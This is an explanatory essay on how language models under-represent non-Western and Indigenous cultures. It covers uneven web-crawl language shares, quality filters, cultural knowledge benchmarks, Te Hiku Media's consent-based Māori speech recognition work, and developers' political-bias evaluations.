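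GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a favourite festival. The suggestions changed people's descriptions more than their choices. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them, while the number choosing sushi rose from none to three. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, which would describe Christmas nearly as well.

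GPT-4o was not told where the writers lived, but it offered Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context. Indian writers therefore had to supply that context before they got suitable suggestions, while American writers got them from the start.

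## What models know about non-Western societies

GPT-4o had information about Indian festivals but didn't mention them until the writer gave it an Indian context. In other cases, the information never reaches the model. For it to appear in a response, someone has to write it down and put it online, a crawler has to collect the page, a filter has to keep it, and the model has to recall it and mention it.

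### From daily life to a web collection

People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, starts from the observation that facts about daily life in a particular place are often missing from sources such as Wikipedia. Oral knowledge and knowledge that a community restricts may never appear online.

Online text is very unevenly divided among languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the number of speakers of 30 languages beside each language's share of pages in an early 2026 crawl by Common Crawl. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives pages per speaker relative to English.

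| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 1 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.30 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 3.8 |
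| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.005 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.008 |

Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has nearly as many web pages as Tamil, with 85 million. Some of this disparity may be measurement error, because the software that identifies languages probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. But Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, has only about a quarter as many pages as Icelandic. The Philippine web is mostly in English, so a model can learn about the Philippines without much Tagalog text. A language's share of web pages is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model could learn about a country.

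A later crawl, from July 2026, gave similar figures. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English had 40.6% of pages and Arabic still had 0.65%, slightly less than Persian at 0.70%, although far more people speak Arabic than Persian.

English is even more overrepresented in shared datasets than on the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 18% of the world's people speak English, but that it accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages and 57% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data.

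Governments supply a noticeable part of the text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how much of FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of non-English web pages, came from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 6.8% for Khmer, mostly from state-controlled outlets, but only 0.2% for Chinese. These figures exclude state media text copied onto other sites, which Waight and colleagues found to be common in Chinese. More text in a local language therefore doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to what local people think.

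Common Crawl is trying to widen its coverage. Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation that runs it, reports that 67 people have helped add more than 4,700 web addresses in languages other than English to the crawler's starting list. The foundation's language detector recognises 160 languages, so it mislabels pages in the thousands of others or leaves them unlabelled.

It is even harder to say how much text comes from each country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart using only the web address, and succeeded for 26%. In a sample of their most reliable labels, only 41% matched the country declared on the page. Any precise figure for, say, the African share of training text is therefore somewhat suspect.

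### What the quality filter keeps

Developers then discard most of what the crawler collected. To filter pages for GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI scored them by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing, and researchers can look up the wealth and education of the area around each school.

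Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores, but each factor had a small effect. Average scores rose by about one percentage point when local home values doubled or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points.

Small effects can add up, however. The researchers' statistical model predicts a gap of about 14 points between the average scores of two very different schools. One is a city school with 2,000 students, in an area where the typical home costs $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The other has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, where the typical home costs $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees.

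Subject matter had a larger effect than place. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The filter was also a poor measure of quality in the usual sense. It gave reliable and unreliable news sources similar scores, and it ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

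The study can't show how GPT-3's filter treated pages from Nigeria or Indonesia, because every article came from an American school. But its results suggest how writing about everyday culture could be lost from training data. The filter gave lower scores to writing that was short, in the first person or about food, and a family's account of what it cooks for a funeral would probably be all three.

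*AboutMe* (2024) tested the effect of geography more directly by running ten quality and language filters on English-language websites whose owners describe themselves. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, and one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a low-scoring category about products and equipment. But some pages scored lower because they contained foreign names or a few paragraphs in another language, which one would expect in English writing about a non-English-speaking place. A country's wealth was not significantly linked to its pages' scores.

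Filters have changed since then. Many developers now score pages by how educational they seem to a language model, or by how closely they resemble good answers to questions, as the Olmo 3 team did. Until recently these filters worked mainly in English and a few other large languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended them to more than 100 languages in three steps:

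- A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, translated about five million web pages into English.
- Two existing English filters scored the translations.
- The researchers trained a small program to predict those scores from the original text, then kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

In effect, a Khmer page passes if a filter built for English would have accepted its translation. The researchers report that models trained on the selected text performed about as well as those trained using other multilingual filters, with no harm to their regional and cultural knowledge. This is only mildly reassuring. Their smallest models scored about 29% on one test of regional knowledge, where guessing would give about 25%, so that test could not have shown much of a loss. They used a second cultural test only on their largest models because smaller ones gave unstable results.

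Developers can also exempt smaller languages from quality filtering. For *Apertus* (2025), an open model from Switzerland, developers kept the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages, including Arabic, Persian and Indonesian, and sampled documents at random in all other languages. Random sampling lets in more junk, but it avoids judging smaller languages by a standard developed for a large one.

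Evidence is mixed on which groups lose the most text to filters for offensive content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3%. That is not the share of all sentences about Central Americans, and a batch of pornographic pages could produce such a figure. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that four of five filtering strategies removed mentions of Western women most often.

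### What models recall

To build BLEnD, researchers recruited native speakers in 16 countries and regions and asked them all the same questions about daily life, in 13 languages. The design partly separates culture from language because it includes places, such as North and South Korea, that share a language but have different ways of life.

GPT-4 was the best model in the original 2024 results, but its scores on short-answer questions differed by as much as 57 percentage points between places. Models tended to do better in the local language when plenty of text exists in it, and better in English when little does. A model can therefore answer a question about Ethiopia correctly in English but fail when asked in Amharic.

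CulturalBench, a benchmark published in 2025, covers 45 countries and regions. On its harder version, people answered 92.4% of questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-4o, answered 61.5% correctly. Models did worst on questions about North Africa, the Middle East and South America. These model scores come from old models, and current ones may do much better.

Burkert and colleagues provide more recent evidence on language, though not on culture. They had models from 2026 translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then checked how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. This implies that going from 0.001% of pages to 0.01% brings roughly the same improvement as going from 1% to 10%. A modest amount of new text could therefore improve translation a great deal for Kinyarwanda but would make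 no visible difference for French. Models still did much worse on languages with little text, but the gap had narrowed with successive releases.

### How varied the answers are

A model may encode many facts about a subject but keep repeating the same few. Wright, Masud and colleagues studied this problem in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which the University of Copenhagen publicised in September 2026 in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, mostly historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They used 200 differently worded English prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay.

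Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated a measure that ecologists use to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of claims that fall into each group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its diversity is about 2.6, because a reader would mostly see the first claim. As a baseline, the researchers applied the same measure to up to 40 Google results for each topic.

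Diversity rose with newer generations of every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest single increases. Every model was still less diverse than the web search. GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 against 3,110 for the search, which made the search 18.7% more diverse. The university's announcement describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than the search, but by these averages it was about 15.7% less varied. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

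Giving a model search results made its answers considerably more diverse. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more errors, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that invents a new date for a battle each time would look more diverse than one that always gives the right date. The researchers acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy.

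The results for different countries need the same caution. When models answered from memory, their answers were similarly diverse for most countries and more diverse for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Models are unlikely to know most about Ethiopia, so invented claims might explain some of its score. Search results increased diversity most for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers ran every search from the United States, and countries with more varied search results gained more (a correlation of 0.73).

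A chatbot can make a narrow range of claims without having a Western bias. For example, it could repeat the same five points about a Brazilian president, all taken from Brazilian historians. It could also make a thousand different claims about that president and still lack a Brazilian perspective, if it drew them all from American newspapers.

Wright and colleagues tested the second problem separately, by matching the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and the reverse was true for no country. This is better evidence of a skew towards English-language accounts, though some of the difference may come from English articles being longer, which would give answers more to match, or from the prompts all being in English. The researchers also chose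 only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia page, which leaves out the subjects that English speakers have neglected most.

### Knowing a practice and mentioning it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to choose a wedding date, and it suggests checking the venue, the weather and the guests' holidays. If asked about Hindu weddings, the same chatbot might correctly explain that many families consult an astrologer to find an auspicious day. It would get full marks on a test that asks about Hindu weddings directly, even though it left the custom out of its general advice.

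GPT-4o did something close to this with Christmas and Diwali, and more training text about Diwali probably would not have fixed the problem. The model had to pick one festival without any information about the user, and tuning often makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. Developers could instead have the model ask where the user lives or offer several customs. Guessing from a name or a turn of phrase is riskier, because models told to answer as a member of a group often exaggerate how that group differs from others.

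The tests described above mostly miss this problem. BLEnD's questions are about particular places, and Wright and colleagues named the event or person in every prompt. Pooling 200 answers also hides how little one user sees. If a model mentions a custom in 1% of its answers, the custom has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 answers, but someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. To measure what a model mentions without being asked, researchers would have to request ordinary advice without naming a country and count whose customs appear.

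### Regional models

Organisations in several regions have built their own models, often by training an existing one further on local text. Versions of Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, have been built on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a model from Mistral.

Further training can change what a model says, as the experiment with Chinese state-scripted articles showed. But a regional model keeps much of its base model's perspective, so a developer in Singapore who builds on Gemma inherits choices that Google's developers made.

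Models developed in a region don't always answer questions about its culture better than foreign models do. On CulturalBench, GPT-4o beat DeepSeek on Chinese culture and Mistral on European culture, perhaps because a stronger general model retains more facts. DeepSeek and Mistral are general-purpose models, so this is weak evidence about regionally adapted models like SEA-LION.

The most useful comparison would give the same questions to a regional model, its base model and the best general model of the same date. If the regional model beat its base, that would show the local text had helped. Beating the general model would also give people in the region a reason to switch, but this is harder because general models are improving in languages with little text. A regional developer that wants the everyday knowledge missing from the web will probably have to ask people who live there, as BLEnD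 did.

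## Indigenous knowledge that is missing or withheld

BLEnD could fill gaps in the web's coverage by asking people about their daily lives, which most people are happy to describe. But people who hold Indigenous knowledge may refuse to share some of it. In an essay for Anthroposphere, a Lakota writer explains that trees commonly die after scientists bore into them, because the hole lets in pests. The writer's mother knew a medicine that prevents this, and the tree she treated is still standing. She told the writer what the medicine was, but the essay leaves it out because the Lakota must keep such knowledge "exclusively for ourselves". Changing a crawler or a quality filter would therefore not put it into a model.

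Much other Indigenous knowledge isn't secret, but it isn't written down either. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, point out that it is often held in stories, songs, dance and ceremony. A transcript of a song preserves the words but may lose who could sing it, when and to whom. The knowledge can also be specific to a small area. A woman named Horseherder told Mongabay (2026) that Navajo people in high deserts, river valleys and dry places each have their own local knowledge. A model that learned one valley's practice and presented it as common to all Navajo people would be wrong about the other places.

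Outsiders made many of the records that do exist. In March 1890, for example, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a wax-cylinder phonograph to Maine to record Passamaquoddy people. The blogger rawveg tells this story in *Scraped Without Asking* to introduce the use of Indigenous archives in AI. A model trained on such records may learn what a visitor recorded without learning whether the visitor had permission to repeat it. Raters are unlikely to notice when permission was missing, since none of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey identified as Indigenous.

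### Running Horse Collin's four objections

Yvette Running Horse Collin, an Oglala Lakota scientist, argued in the journal *Science* in 2026 that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *Is indigenous science really science?*, quotes the article at length before disputing it. (He is not the philosopher Coyne who classified the roles of raters.)

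Running Horse Collin argues that models can't learn what nobody has published, and that little Indigenous knowledge has been published. She also argues that translation loses too much, because Indigenous languages express several scientific principles at once, along with how they work together, and nobody can yet translate this into the "linear world of Western science". This claim is hard to assess without examples. All translation loses something, and models have been getting better at languages with little text, but a model could translate a sentence fluently and still miss the concept.

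She also objects that models treat Western data as the "control", the baseline in an experiment, and would therefore use Western methods to assess the validity of Indigenous claims. This seems likely, given that developers reward models for agreeing with published research. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by showing a model the same observation twice, attributed once to Lakota elders and once to a university, and comparing how skeptical the two responses are.

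The last and most fundamental objection is that an enquiry without an ethical purpose has no right answer. Running Horse Collin writes that Western researchers aim to gather facts and pass them on, but that for Indigenous scientists "information must come with a purpose". For the Lakota, that purpose is to preserve life. Afraid of Bear and Running Horse Collin describe the goals of Lakota science as sustainability, alignment and ecological balance.

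A chatbot, by contrast, will explain a medicinal plant both to a Lakota student and to a company hoping to patent an extract, usually without finding out why either is asking. Even if developers obtained every Lakota text and translated it perfectly, they would resolve the first two objections but not this one.

### Building AI on Indigenous ideas

Other Lakota scholars think it is worth trying. The Oglala Lakota artist and scholar Suzanne Kite directs Wíhaŋble S'a, an AI research centre that received a $500,000 grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2024, according to Chronogram. The centre belongs to Abundant Intelligences, a six-year programme led by Indigenous researchers. According to Indigenous AI, the programme has 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand.

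Lewis and colleagues explain the programme by arguing that the AI industry's underlying problem is its idea of what knowledge is, and that this partly causes its ethical failures. They say engineers tend to assume that a user is an individual who puts personal well-being first, that text can be separated from its context, and that useful knowledge comes only from reasoning about how to reach a goal.

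Lewis and colleagues take as their main example a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Lewis and colleagues object that this makes intelligence the property of a single agent. In the Indigenous traditions they draw on, an agent is born into relationships with other people, animals and land, and acting intelligently includes looking after them. If a user asked how to take a core from an old tree, an assistant built on Legg and Hutter's definition would explain the technique, while one built on these traditions might first discuss whether the tree can spare the wood and who else depends on the tree.

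They also trace Legg and Hutter's definition back to a 1994 statement in which Linda Gottfredson claimed that racial groups differ in average IQ, and they conclude that the definition rests on the same racial hierarchy. This argument is much weaker, because people can define intelligence as achieving goals without ranking races, and we can't learn from the definition's history how a chatbot answers a question about the Lakota.

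The paper is a research plan, so it can't show that AI built on Indigenous ideas works better. The programme has also accepted a serious shortage of data. According to its announcement on EurekAlert!, collecting it ethically from Indigenous communities yields "miniscule" amounts compared with what large companies use. The researchers hope this will push them towards methods that need less data.

### Jerry Coyne's reply

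Jerry Coyne argues that folk observations from any culture become part of science only when somebody tests them, so there are no separate and equal "Indigenous" and "Western" sciences. He accepts that Indigenous peoples have discovered important things. Willow bark led to aspirin, cinchona bark to quinine, and the arrow poison curare to muscle relaxants. English milkmaids likewise noticed that people who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox, and Edward Jenner turned this observation into a vaccine by testing it.

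He adds that most folk remedies fail. An American government programme spent $2.5 billion over ten years testing herbal and other alternative treatments, and almost none worked, according to a 2009 news report he quotes. Echinacea didn't help colds and ginkgo didn't help memory, though ginger may have reduced nausea from chemotherapy. This is good evidence against trusting a remedy just because it is traditional, but it is weaker evidence about Indigenous medicine than he implies, because the failures include modern supplements such as glucosamine and shark cartilage.

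His central claim is right about many remedies but too strict as a definition of knowledge. He contradicts himself by writing that Indigenous people can "acquire knowledge through trial and error", as Polynesian navigators did, and later that no folk claim counts as knowledge until modern science has tested it. A navigator who repeatedly finds a small island hundreds of miles away has excellent reason to trust the method, whether or not a scientist has checked it.

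The two statements are easier to reconcile if what matters most is how clearly people can see their mistakes. A navigator with a bad method soon fails to find land, but a healer with a useless cold remedy sees nearly every patient recover, because colds go away by themselves. Controlled trials matter most in cases like the healer's. This would also explain why Coyne's examples of success include navigation and mussel farming, while his examples of failure are mostly treatments for conditions that vary or improve on their own.

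Lewis and colleagues are closer to his view on this point than the argument about two sciences suggests. They write that Indigenous ways of knowing include observing, forming hypotheses and testing them, as well as practices that Western science leaves out.

### What a test of the tree medicine could settle

The dispute runs together questions about facts, purposes and permission, which the tree medicine helps to separate.

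Whether the medicine works is a question of fact. One surviving tree is weak evidence, because the writer says only that bored trees commonly die. In a fair test, researchers would bore a hundred similar trees, treat fifty chosen at random, and count the survivors in each group some years later. If 45 treated trees and 25 untreated ones survived, Coyne would have good reason to accept the claim.

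The Lakota would not have to reveal the recipe for this test. Someone from the community could apply the medicine while other people chose and counted the trees. Scientists would reasonably want the ingredients too, so they could repeat the test elsewhere and find out why the medicine worked, but the basic claim could pass Coyne's standard without them.

Whether to bore into the trees is a question of values. Knowing that the medicine works doesn't settle whether it is right to damage a hundred living trees to find out. Running Horse Collin's insistence on purpose applies here, though she overstates the contrast with Western science. Medical researchers need ethical approval before they begin a trial, and regulators can stop one that harms patients. *If Indigenous Peoples Stand with the Sciences, Will Scientists Stand with Us?* (Bang, Marin and Medin, 2018) criticises the common habit of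 treating science as a single, value-neutral thing. Values can determine which questions scientists ask without changing the results, such as how many trees survive.

Even if the trial succeeded, the survival figures would not give a company the right to sell the medicine or a developer the right to add the recipe to a training set. Coyne's argument is about what deserves to be called knowledge, and he could be right about that while the Lakota were also right to keep the recipe to themselves.

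### How often models get Indigenous peoples wrong

There is much more testimony than measurement on this subject. In *The Spinoff*'s report on Māori work with AI, a man named Shedlock says that AI doesn't understand what respect looks like to Māori, or its roots in ceremonies such as the pōwhiri, a formal welcome. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) write in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that language tools made by outsiders are often inaccurate and reinforce negative biases, but they give no error rate. Lewis and colleagues claim more broadly that AI systems have severe flaws, but the five works they cite for this date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

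Claims that chatbots invent Indigenous traditions, or credit one people with another's, rest mostly on anecdotes. Such errors are likely because models have little text to learn from on many of these subjects, but that shortage doesn't establish how common the errors are.

A good test would also be unusually hard to build. Someone has to decide which answers are correct, and Horseherder's description of Navajo knowledge suggests that people in different landscapes could give different correct answers to the same question. To test restricted knowledge, researchers would have to obtain information they were not supposed to have, and publishing the test would reveal it. If a chatbot made up a recipe for the tree medicine, the people who know the real recipe could not correct it without giving that recipe away.

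Language is easier to measure because any speaker can check a transcript. The best-documented example comes from New Zealand, where Leoni and colleagues work for Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the northern town of Kaitaia.

### How Te Hiku Media collected Māori speech

British colonisation nearly destroyed te reo Māori, the Māori language. From 1867, the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils for speaking te reo. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the share of Māori who spoke te reo later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Te Hiku has broadcast in the language since 1990, and its large archive includes recordings of people born in the nineteenth century.

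In 2016, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, began interviewing native speakers in their nineties. He wanted learners to see a transcript as they listened, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. A speech recognition model could have transcribed the interviews, but training one normally requires thousands of hours of transcribed recordings.

Te Hiku avoided this problem by writing sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asking people to record themselves reading them. Many learners could read a sentence aloud even if they couldn't transcribe an elder's speech. Te Hiku contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings.

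Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made about 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. She said Te Hiku had promised to act as *kaitiaki*, or guardians, of the audio, which contributors would continue to own. A Māori data scientist who joined the project thought no outside organisation could have achieved this. That is plausible, since a $5,000 prize works out at only $2 per person.

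### How well the system works

Te Hiku's first model, built on free software from the Mozilla Foundation, had an accuracy of 86%. Leoni and colleagues use a more exact measure:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

They report that this error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the model improved and its training audio grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives an accuracy of 92%, but Lee wrote it for Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku uses. An 86% accuracy for the first model doesn't fit well with an initial error rate of 27%, so the figures probably come from different versions or different test recordings. The improvement within Te Hiku's own test is more informative than any comparison between these sources.

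A lower error rate does not always mean a better model. Native speakers in Te Hiku's region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), but still write it with "wh". Earlier models spelled these words correctly. A new version had a lower overall error rate but transcribed words such as *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua". *Haka* means to perform or dance, and the result is gibberish.

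An average can easily hide this. Suppose an old model makes 120 errors in 1,000 words. A new one fixes 30 of them but splits ten "wh" words in two. Each split counts as one wrong word and one extra word, so the new model makes 120 − 30 + 20 = 110 errors. Its error rate has improved from 12% to 11%, yet it now misspells the way local people talk. (The numbers are invented.)

Te Hiku's language specialists read the transcripts as well as the scores, and they refused to release the model until the engineers fixed the problem, which misrepresented the five tribes Te Hiku answers to. The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can begin a sentence. Both mistakes raise the error rate, but the specialists were willing to release a model with the second one because either word was grammatical in the sentences concerned.

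The engineers suspected that 930 hours of English recordings, added to make the model bilingual, had caused it to transcribe every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic recordings that switch between languages. The fault disappeared and the overall error rate improved. Because they added both sets at once, it isn't clear which caused the improvements.

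A small amount of good data can be very useful when languages are related. A researcher in the Cook Islands built on the Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. Telkom University (2026) describes a separate project that built an effective synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings. These projects also had advantages that many communities lack. Te reo Māori resembles English in its alphabet, sounds and word construction, and the Māori population is fairly large. The Makah of the Pacific Northwest have only about a dozen speakers left, and one Makah word can express a whole English sentence.

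Te Hiku's model transcribes speech, and it could transcribe a story perfectly without containing any information about what the story means. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much information a chatbot has about Māori life. This also means a community can train a model on its language while keeping some of its knowledge private. Te Hiku's staff check recordings before using them for training, and restrict access to knowledge that isn't open to everyone.

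### Why Te Hiku turned away from technology companies

The local tribes allowed Te Hiku to digitise its archive. Jones and Keoni Mahelona, the station's Hawaiian technology chief, decided against storing the recordings on Facebook or YouTube because uploading them would have let those companies use them as they liked, so Te Hiku built its own platform. Outside data scientists must ask before trying anything new with the data, and Te Hiku has stopped working with some because, in Jones's words, they "just want access to our data".

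Companies later approached Māori speakers directly. When Duolingo, the American language-learning company, wanted to develop Māori lessons, Jones complained that the people who had beaten the language out of Māori would now "sell it back to us as a service". Taken literally, this is unfair to Duolingo, which had nothing to do with colonial schools. His economic complaint is stronger, because speakers would supply the valuable part of the product while the company would control it and keep most of the profit.

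Te Hiku's licence is meant to prevent this. Organisations may use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. The licence also forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. As of 2022, no other organisation had used it, and some people doubted that it could be enforced.

A licence also can't protect recordings that a company obtains elsewhere. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that the training data for Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in September 2022, included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. This was 0.2% of Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the model in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case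 study in Colonisation*. Willison quotes their main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release it for anyone to use.

OpenAI trained Whisper on audio taken from the web, which can reasonably be defended because it produced a free tool that a Māori student can use without asking anyone. But someone who puts a radio interview online for other Māori to hear hasn't obviously agreed to let a commercial company train a model on it. Once OpenAI had released Whisper publicly, neither the company nor Te Hiku could realistically remove the Māori data from every copy.

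Te Hiku is willing to work with large companies in some circumstances, and Jones and Mahelona accept that they will need to if they want phones to understand te reo Māori. The Indigenous technologist Michael Running Wolf points out that when a language is kept out of commercial technology, its speakers have to use another language on their phones.

### The CARE principles and the right to stay out

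Te Hiku's rules are an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that Indigenous peoples should govern data about them. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) defines Indigenous data broadly, as any data about Indigenous peoples, from them, or collected on their territories. The best-known statement of the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019 in response to the earlier FAIR principles. The FAIR principles are meant to make scientific data easy to share by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The CARE principles also cover who benefits from data and who makes decisions about it.

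| Principle | What it asks for | A matching practice at Te Hiku |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the use of its data | Licensees must pass benefits back to Māori |
| Authority to control | The community decides who uses the data and how | Outside data scientists need approval |
| Responsibility | Users support the community and build its skills | Internships for Māori data scientists |
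| Ethics | The community's welfare guides decisions throughout | Holding back the model that misspelt local speech |

These principles conflict with a common remedy for biased models, which is to add more data from whoever is missing. Whisper was an improvement by that standard because it included a language that many companies ignored, but it may have been a step backwards under CARE. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to build Indigenous knowledge into AI from the start. That can work for knowledge a community wants to share, but the Lakota writer's family would presumably prefer that their medicine had never been included.

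International bodies have begun to recognise the difference between knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is withheld. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises a September 2026 meeting that UNESCO held with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group. The meeting's conclusions call for a move from including Indigenous peoples to giving them real decision-making power, and propose "data commons" in which communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. Restricted knowledge can also enter a training set through an academic paper that reveals it. According to Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026), a team led by Lydia Jennings has written guidelines for researchers and publishers on handling Indigenous data.

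None of these proposals fully settles who speaks for a community. Shedlock argues that information about a Māori family or tribe is inherently collective, so no individual can own it. But Te Hiku promised individual contributors that they would keep ownership of their recordings, and companies have found Māori speakers willing to work with them. If one elder wants to teach a chatbot a story and another elder of the same tribe objects, a developer can't respect both wishes, and consulting the community does not yet resolve the conflict. Te Hiku is better placed than most to handle such disagreements because it already answers to five tribes, which gave permission for the archive before anyone trained a model on it.

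## What the evidence means for claims of objectivity

Te Hiku Media openly builds its models for Māori speakers and is accountable to five tribes, while the largest developers promise a model that takes nobody's side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" as a default behaviour. Objectivity is still a default, and OpenAI says a user can override it only with an explicit instruction.

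To measure political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Its own GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than two older models, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate its standard scored above zero.

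OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people aren't asking about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls the goal even-handedness. In training, the company rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. To test for even-handedness, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for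 Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison with GPT-5 is a little unfair because Claude had a system prompt with instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Gemini had none either, but it ranked first. The test mostly covered current American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

### The American rules on "woke AI"

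The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

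In practice, the second principle is closer to a transparency rule than a ban, because it lets developers deliberately build in a partisan or ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. Developers can meet this requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results.

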